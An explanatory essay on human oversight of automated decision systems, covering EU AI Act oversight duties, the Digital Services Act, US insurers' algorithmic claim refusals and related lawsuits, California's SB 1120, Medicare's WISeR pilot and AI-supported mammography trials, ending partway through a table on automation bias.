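According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so the exemption never applies to it. Profiling means automatically evaluating things like a person's work performance or reliability, which most tools that rank people do. The European Commission gives the example of a job-matching system whose recommendations affect which candidates employers hear about. That system can't use the exemption, even though an employer makes the final choice.

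According to the Commission's draft guidelines, as described in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person to the process doesn't help if that person can't in practice overturn the output. This closes the most obvious loophole, in which an employer has a manager approve a ranking and calls the software an assistant.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, partly for public accountability. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but they may have little reason to if the entry looks harmless.

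### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mostly addressed to providers. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
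- stop it safely.

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that flags exam cheating may need fewer controls than one that runs a power grid.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can otherwise organise the work as they like. A bank can appoint one of its own credit analysts, and a retailer can appoint a personnel manager. Neither article requires these people to hold a licence or be independent of the deployer.

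These requirements satisfy some of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight better than others. The authority to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and training gives them epistemic access. The warning about automation bias and the duty to support staff help somewhat with self-control. But neither article requires fitting intentions. Someone who understands the system perfectly and has full authority over it can still decide every doubtful case in the employer's favour. The experiment in which lending and recruitment staff put their company's interests first suggests this omission is serious.

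There are reasonable grounds for the AI Act not requiring every overseer to be licensed or independent of the organisation using the system. Annex III covers schools, border posts and waterworks, and no single licence could certify people to oversee systems in all of them. An outsider may also know too little about the workplace to recognise a mistake. The Act leaves other duties in EU and national law intact, so a member state can still require a doctor or a judge where it can justify doing so. Whether an overseer needs a qualification therefore depends on the sector and the country.

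Parliament's phrase "able to overrule" could mean either that a person must approve each decision, which Baum and Laux call a gate, or that a person must be able to step in, which they call a switch. The general duty in Article 14 requires only a switch.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, which is the kind of information Uber's drivers lacked.

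### Stricter rules for recognising faces

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The copy of Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is therefore outside the category.

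For identification systems, Article 14(5) also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, so the second opinion is not necessarily independent.

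The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists software for finding public figures in media archives as high-risk. An archivist might therefore need a colleague's confirmation before acting on a match with a politician, even in a country where the police are exempt from the check. The exception makes sense for a border guard alone on a night shift, but the wording doesn't limit it to urgent cases or small posts.

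Article 5 bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Where an exception applies, Article 5(3) requires a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours.

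### A police search, from request to annual report

Suppose that in 2028 police suspect a man of armed robbery and want to run facial recognition on a week of footage from a railway station to find out where he went. Because the footage is recorded, the search falls under Article 26(10), which is less strict than the rule for live use.

The police must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, to authorise the search. They should ask beforehand, or at the latest within 48 hours. The court or authority checks the legal grounds, including whether the search goes beyond what is strictly necessary to investigate this robbery. If it refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. Unlike Article 5(3), Article 26(10) doesn't explicitly require the administrative authority to be independent.

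The software then compares the suspect with the faces in the footage. If there are 200,000 faces and it wrongly matches one in 10,000, it produces 20 false matches. If an officer wrongly confirms 10% of those, about two get past the first check. If a second officer is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, an average of 0.2 get past both checks, or about one in every five searches. In practice, the second check would probably help less, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both officers. A second check also loses more correct matches. If each officer wrongly rejects 5% of them, together they reject almost 10%.

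Even if national law has waived the two-person check, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. Before arresting a man the software had picked out, they would need other evidence, such as a ticket bought with his bank card.

Afterwards, the police must document the search in the case file. The market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can request those records, except for sensitive operational data. They also receive annual reports on the force's use of the technology. Their checks come too late to help someone the police have already arrested by mistake, but they can reveal a force that searches too often.

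The Act divides the two qualities that Parliament mentioned between different people. In this example, the judge is independent of the police but has no particular skill in comparing faces, while the officers may have that skill but work for the police. This division is sensible as long as both groups do their jobs.

However, the police don't need authorisation to use the system for the initial identification of a potential suspect, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If they have only a shop camera's picture of an unknown robber, they may be able to search a database for his name without asking a judge. A false match could be especially harmful at this stage, since it may be the only reason an innocent person comes under suspicion.

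### Qualified staff and outside bodies under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act allows a platform to use software to make decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint and bars the platform from relying solely on automated means. The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or mention a licence. For a post in Hungarian that may be defamatory, the relevant qualifications would presumably include fluent Hungarian and some knowledge of defamation law.

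A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies, which must have relevant expertise and be independent of both platforms and users, including financially. They are the closest match in either law to Parliament's "independent oversight by qualified professionals", although the required expertise need not come from belonging to a profession. They cannot impose a binding settlement, which is their main weakness. A platform must engage with them in good faith, but it can refuse to restore the post.

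Platforms pay most of the fees, but users choose which certified body hears the dispute, so a body that wants more cases could try to attract users by ruling in their favour.

Dispute bodies must report their caseloads and outcomes every year. Disputed cases are not a random sample, so a high reversal rate does not prove that platforms get most decisions wrong. In a hypothetical example, a platform makes a million decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Users dispute 5% of the wrong decisions and 0.1% of the correct ones, and the outside body judges every dispute correctly. It would then reverse about half of the disputed decisions.

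| | Wrong decisions disputed | Correct decisions disputed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, few unfounded disputes | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |
| 2% wrong, more unfounded disputes | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| 10% wrong, few unfounded disputes | 5,000 | 900 | 85% |

In the second row, users dispute 0.5% of the correct decisions instead of 0.1%. The platform is as accurate as before, yet its reversal rate falls by two thirds. To estimate the overall error rate, somebody would have to review a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones. Reversals are still useful to the users who win them, and a cluster of similar ones can point to a fault in the software.

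### The delay to December 2027

The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by product safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities that were not ready on time.

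The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says companies shouldn't expect another extension just because the standards are still missing. Article 5 of the AI Act, which limits live facial recognition, has applied since February 2025, but the Act's rules on searching recorded footage do not apply yet.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell a hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so those employers wouldn't have to meet Article 26 either. The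 advantage is limited because unchanged software soon becomes outdated, but a provider would still have a reason to delay a redesign that made the tool safer.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities. A police force with an older face recognition system might not have to follow Article 26(10) until then, so the robbery search above assumes a newer system.

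### Can anyone verify the power to override?

Bauer mainly objects that Article 14 demands an ability inspectors can't see. They can confirm that an employer appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would notice and reject a wrong output. The ability also fades when the system works well. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description fits what companies do. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

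Bauer supports the argument with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, which an organisational chart would not have revealed, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not decisions, so it doesn't show that the clinicians did worse with the software than without it.

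Inspectors can check more than paperwork, however. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs. If the provider designed them to record this, the logs could show how long reviewers spent on each case and whether their overrides took effect. An authority could also ask an overseer to reverse a decision while an inspector watches, or check how many planted errors the reviewers catch. Planting errors tests reviewers' ability directly, so Bauer goes too far when he claims that regulators can verify it no better than clients can. But Articles 14 and 26 don't require deployers to run such tests.

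The logs may also be deleted too soon. Deployers must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Dutch authority fined Uber six years after the drivers' complaint. If a company deletes its logs after six months, an investigator who arrives a year later will have to rely on whatever other records the company kept.

Market surveillance depends on authorities that some countries set up late. Some systems have other supervisors. The Commission oversees AI built into the largest online platforms, starting from the risk assessments and outside audits that the Digital Services Act requires. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

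Technical standards could make inspections more consistent by specifying what logs must contain or how a stop function should work. Providers who follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially referenced, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed. Even a good standard would mostly test the product, so it could miss workplace problems that make a well-designed override button useless, such as a manager punishing people for pressing it.

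The guidelines are also incomplete. The European Commission published its draft on classifying systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. The draft isn't binding and only helps companies with that classification. Separate guidelines on meeting the requirements, which could explain what effective oversight looks like in practice, are still to come.

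Until the duties apply, Bauer expects contracts to settle the question, if anything does. A provider could promise to pay a client whenever its human backup fails. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the payment has to be twice the loss for the client to break even on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human expertise as a reason to enforce one. The promise would also protect only the client. A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected isn't a party to the contract and would normally have no claim under it.

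## Health insurers' automated refusals of treatment

The EU's AI Act doesn't require the people who oversee a system to hold a licence. Many American states, by contrast, require a licensed doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. But that doctor usually works for the insurer, and may see only claims the insurer's software has already marked for refusal.

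Public health and sound social security finances, both public interests listed in the Proportionality Test Directive, conflict here, although the directive has no force in the United States. Public health suffers when patients go without care they need, but paying for care that does not help patients weakens the finances of public programmes such as Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities.

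### How utilisation review works

In utilisation review, an insurer decides whether treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered. The review can take place before the treatment (prior authorisation), during it, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. If the insurer refuses beforehand, the patient may never get the treatment. A refusal during a nursing home stay may end the stay, and a refusal afterwards leaves someone to pay the bill.

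Typically, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's payroll, decides it. Software can check whether the treatment matches the diagnosis, predict how much care a patient will need, or identify requests that don't need human review.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

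Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. A simple lookup table could flag the claims.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Ten minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 150 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would add to the cost of medicine.

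Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what happened to the claims that failed the check. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved.

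Cigna also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. This makes PxDx less dangerous than a refusal in advance, though a patient who had to pay $350 for one blood test may hesitate to have another.

Cigna's own estimates for a nerve test show why the doctors' speed mattered. In 2014 the company was paying for the test without review. Managers expected that adding it to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. Even at $200 each, proper reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so the refusals saved money only if nobody spent much time on them. A rule that requires real review therefore protects some patients even when no review takes place, because the insurer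 will find it cheaper to pay their claims, though it will also pay for some useless tests.

The Associated Press (2023) reported that Cigna customers filed a class action in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023, alleging that California law required the company to examine claims individually. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1.2-second figure but cites ProPublica for it, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm it.

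### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns people with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare. These patients had just left hospital and still needed care. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The program estimates how much more care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients.

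Patients and their families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who did not follow its estimates. They also say that when a patient won an appeal, the company promptly issued another refusal. Some patients paid for their own care and others went without, and the plaintiffs link the refusals to deaths and worse injuries.

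UnitedHealth Group gives its most detailed reply in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review each patient's clinical information individually. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff plan care. According to the court, the company denied in 2024 that it used the program at all, although that denial may have concerned only coverage decisions.

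Both accounts could be partly true. If the program estimates that a patient needs 16 days in a nursing facility and the coordinator refers the case to a doctor on day 17, the doctor makes the decision, but the software has determined when the stay is reviewed. A doctor who sees the estimate may also give it more weight than the patient's condition justifies. Finding out whether this happens would require comparing the dates of the refusals with the program's estimates.

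In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces state law. He let the contract claims proceed because the company had promised in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process, since the company's alleged conduct would have made that virtually impossible. At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are.

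The surviving claims depend on one sentence in the insurer's contract. An insurer could rewrite that sentence next year and leave future patients with nothing to sue over. Patients are also losing other ways to sue under state law. In July 2026, a federal appeals court in California ruled that patients couldn't use state law to challenge how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

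In March 2026 the Minnesota court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records about how the nH Predict program works, what the company hoped to gain from it, how the company paid and assessed the staff involved, and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code. The magistrate judge did not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions.

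She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase can't show how much the software contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong. The new records could help answer both questions, but ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that they won't be public.

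UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, still denies the central allegations. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. As of 18 September, Georgetown Law's case docket listed no ruling on whether the lawsuit can proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

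### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

California responded to cases like these with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and added rules for the software. State law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse treatment on medical grounds, which made refusal a reserved activity in the EU directive's terms.

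The central rule in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is that a software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A licence alone does not qualify a professional to decide every case, so a dermatologist, for example, may not be the right person to refuse spinal surgery.

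The tool must also use the patient's own records and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and must let regulators inspect the tool.

If a surgeon asks a California insurer to approve a spinal operation, for example, software can point out that the records show no sign the patient tried physiotherapy first, but a competent professional has to read the file and decide. The insurer normally has five business days once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. If it refuses, it must explain the clinical reasons and give the surgeon the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. This should discourage reviewers from signing refusals in bulk. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, and calls from even a small share of the doctors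 affected would have taken up most of her day.

SB 1120 covers reviews after treatment as well as before it, so it would apply to a Californian version of PxDx if doctors signed refusals without opening the files. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that he found it hard to imagine how a review lasting seconds, as Cigna's allegedly did, could comply even with the older rules. The new law makes the duty clearer, but it sets no minimum time for a review, and a doctor can still open a file without reading it.

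Much therefore depends on inspections by the state's Department of Managed Health Care, which must check compliance during its periodic surveys of health plans. The department can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Its inspectors could catch a case like Cigna's without understanding an algorithm, by dividing each doctor's working hours by the number of refusals that doctor signed. Cigna already counted the refusals on monthly scorecards, but SB 1120 doesn't require insurers to report such numbers.

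The ban also covers only refusals made for medical reasons. A computer can still reject a claim because the patient's policy has expired or the form has the wrong code. That is sensible, since a doctor has nothing to add about an expired policy, but it gives insurers a reason to present a medical objection as a coding error.

*Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, from the office of Senator Josh Becker, names the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, as the bill's sponsor. The association's members have an interest in making their own requests harder to refuse. The senator's office reported no registered opposition to the bill at that point, which suggests that insurers thought they could tolerate it.

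The law would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case even if they had all lived in California, because federal standards displace almost all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The California law applies to plans under Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, only if any necessary federal approvals are in place and federal funding is not at risk. Federal law on employee benefits also generally exempts employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if they hire an insurer to run the plan. Patients may not know which kind of plan they have until they try to complain.

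### The insurer's doctor and the outside doctor

An insurer's medical director is qualified but not independent. SB 1120 requires the director to be competent and attentive, but lets the insurer employ them, set their workload and decide whether to promote them.

Independent medical review is a separate safeguard, in which a doctor outside the company examines a refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, used it after Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The outside doctor had read the records, but according to ProPublica the first Cigna doctor had not, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from independence and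 how much from reading the records.

Medicare Advantage patients can appeal first to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews coverage decisions. If it upholds the refusal, they can ask it to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. This process is much closer to the European Parliament's "independent oversight by qualified professionals" than any review inside the insurer, but it starts only when the patient or a relative files an appeal.

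### What reversed refusals can and can't show

Few people appeal refusals. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would contest a PxDx refusal. The plaintiffs against UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of claim refusals, and more than 80% of prior authorisation refusals, are reversed on appeal. They treat this as evidence that the company knew nH Predict was inaccurate. UnitedHealth disputes the figures and says that one of them appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general.

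As with disputes under the Digital Services Act, the cases that people contest aren't a random sample, so even an undisputed reversal rate of 90% would leave the overall error rate highly uncertain. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 of them win. The insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every other refusal was right, to 99.5%, if every other refusal was wrong.

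Patients who are very ill, or who trust the insurer's letter, may not appeal a wrong refusal. Some reversals happen only because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the first reviewer's decision may have been reasonable. If UnitedHealth did issue new refusals to patients who had just won an appeal, a single patient could account for several reversals.

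A fairly small random sample would give a much better estimate, without requiring patients to file anything. If outside doctors examined 200 uncontested refusals and found 40 wrong, the error rate among all such refusals would be about 20%, give or take six percentage points.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers just over a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds.

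In Medicare's pilot, a different company handles requests in each state, with the help of AI. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's coverage rules haven't changed, and the pilot excludes emergencies and cases where delay would be dangerous. The software can't make the final decision to withhold payment, because an appropriately licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

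The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists, points out that the companies earn more when they deny more claims. CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

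Penalties can deter wrongful refusals only if they are large enough. If a company earned 10% of the price of each treatment it refused, it would earn $100 by refusing a $1,000 injection. If CMS discovered only one in 20 wrongful refusals, the penalty for each one discovered would have to exceed $2,000 before wrongful refusals lost the company money. These figures are invented, but the problem is real because few patients appeal.

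CMS fairly replies that the old system was also biased. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so they earn more by doing more. The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI* reported that CMS sees this as an "inherent incentive" towards unnecessary treatment. Average Medicare spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Both the doctor who requests the treatment and the company that reviews it have an interest in the outcome.

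The first results show that the pilot reduced treatment, but not whether it reduced waste. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that between January and June, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need prior authorisation, so the new requirement probably caused the decline. Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

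Refusals may explain only part of the decline. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who used to make one five-hour round trip for each back injection. Under WISeR he had to make two, and when the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill out a form, he didn't go. If patients like him give up, or doctors stop asking, fewer people get injections even if no request is refused. The clinician requirement doesn't protect these patients, because there is no request for a clinician to review.

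The pilot also had practical problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that within three months the agency had sent queries or requests for corrective action to at least four of the six companies. The correspondence described late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

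Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on the targeted services in 2024, so much of the possible saving comes from one kind of product, whose price had risen sharply. Lowering that price might achieve much of the saving without requiring patients to get permission for an injection.

### Why software may approve but not refuse

Insurers have a good case for automation. A program can approve a routine request in seconds, which spares the patient a wait and leaves doctors more time for difficult cases. It also applies the same criteria to everyone, while two human reviewers may disagree. But consistency helps only if the criteria are right, and one wrong entry on Cigna's list could affect thousands of patients a year.

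Most rules allow approvals without a clinician, but not refusals. WISeR requires a clinician only for a recommendation not to pay, and UnitedHealth says that its coordinators may approve care but not refuse it. California's statute is less clear, though the more natural reading is that it lets software approve requests. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which on its own would seem to rule out automatic approvals. But that sentence refers back to a provision about refusals and changes, and another provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

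It makes sense to treat automatic refusals differently from automatic approvals because a doctor has already examined the patient and recommended the treatment. An approval accepts that doctor's judgement, but a refusal overrules it without another qualified person having looked at the case. A wrong approval usually wastes money, with the loss generally spread over everyone who pays premiums or taxes, while a wrong refusal can leave one person without care that money can't replace later.

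Some approvals cause harm, because unnecessary surgery carries risks and fraudulent claims can be expensive. Hardly anyone appeals against an approval, so these mistakes are even harder to find than wrongful refusals. The insurer has to check a sample of approvals to find them.

Automating approvals can also influence refusals. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the pilot, quotes Cohere Health, the WISeR company in Texas, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". It also reports an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests in Texas succeeded on the first try. Both can be true, since the remaining 38% may have lacked documents or gone to a clinician who turned them down. But the clinician might know that the software had not approved a request, which could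 influence the decision.

Suppose doctors send an insurer 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unnecessary. The software immediately approves 800, including 10 of the unnecessary ones, and leaves the other 200 to the insurer's doctors. Of those 200, 90 are unnecessary, or 45%, compared with 10% of the original requests. A reviewer who has learned to expect this may start by assuming that a request is suspect. Although the software refused nobody, a reviewer who refused all 200 requests would be right almost half the time and would wrongly refuse 110 patients.

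Mixing in some requests that the software would have approved makes this assumption less reliable, and the Dutch data protection authority suggests a similar approach for fraud checks. The insurer also chooses how readily the software approves requests. If it tightened the settings so that only 600 requests were approved immediately, 200 more patients would have to wait for a doctor's review. California's SB 1120, which bans software that delays care, might apply to these patients, but it doesn't specify whether waiting for a human reviewer counts as a delay.

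## AI that reads scans and renews prescriptions

California's SB 1120 allows only licensed professionals to refuse treatment on medical grounds. Elsewhere in medicine, hospitals and regulators are testing how far they can reduce review by professionals. A clinician who checks each decision may catch a dangerous mistake, but clinicians are scarce, and waiting too long for one can also harm patients.

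The best evidence comes from a large randomised trial in breast screening that compared two levels of review. A test for diabetic eye disease already works without a doctor reading the images, and Utah plans to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

### Replacing the second radiologist with a score

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A consensus conference or an arbiter may then settle difficult cases. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's programme read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries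 struggle to sustain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

The second radiologist is a qualified professional independent of the first, though both work for the same programme. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software took over much of that second role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

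Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. The detection and recall figures below come from earlier analyses of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The group sizes are from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

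| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

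Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this standard. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

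The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table work out at about 75 more cancers detected in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. On those figures, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and treating them early may help. Others might never have caused trouble. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the sensitivity figure just as detecting dangerous cancers does. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

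MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so it doesn't show that the first reading can be dropped too. The trial also tested dropping the second reading together with software that helped radiologists with suspicious areas. That help may have added more detections than were lost without the second reader, so a programme that adopted the software's scores without it couldn't rely on the result.

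Hospitals can also use the software as an extra check. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' judgement independent of the software, but they still have to read every mammogram.

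### Experienced radiologists also follow wrong advice

When only one radiologist reads a mammogram, more depends on how that person reacts to the software. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

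| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
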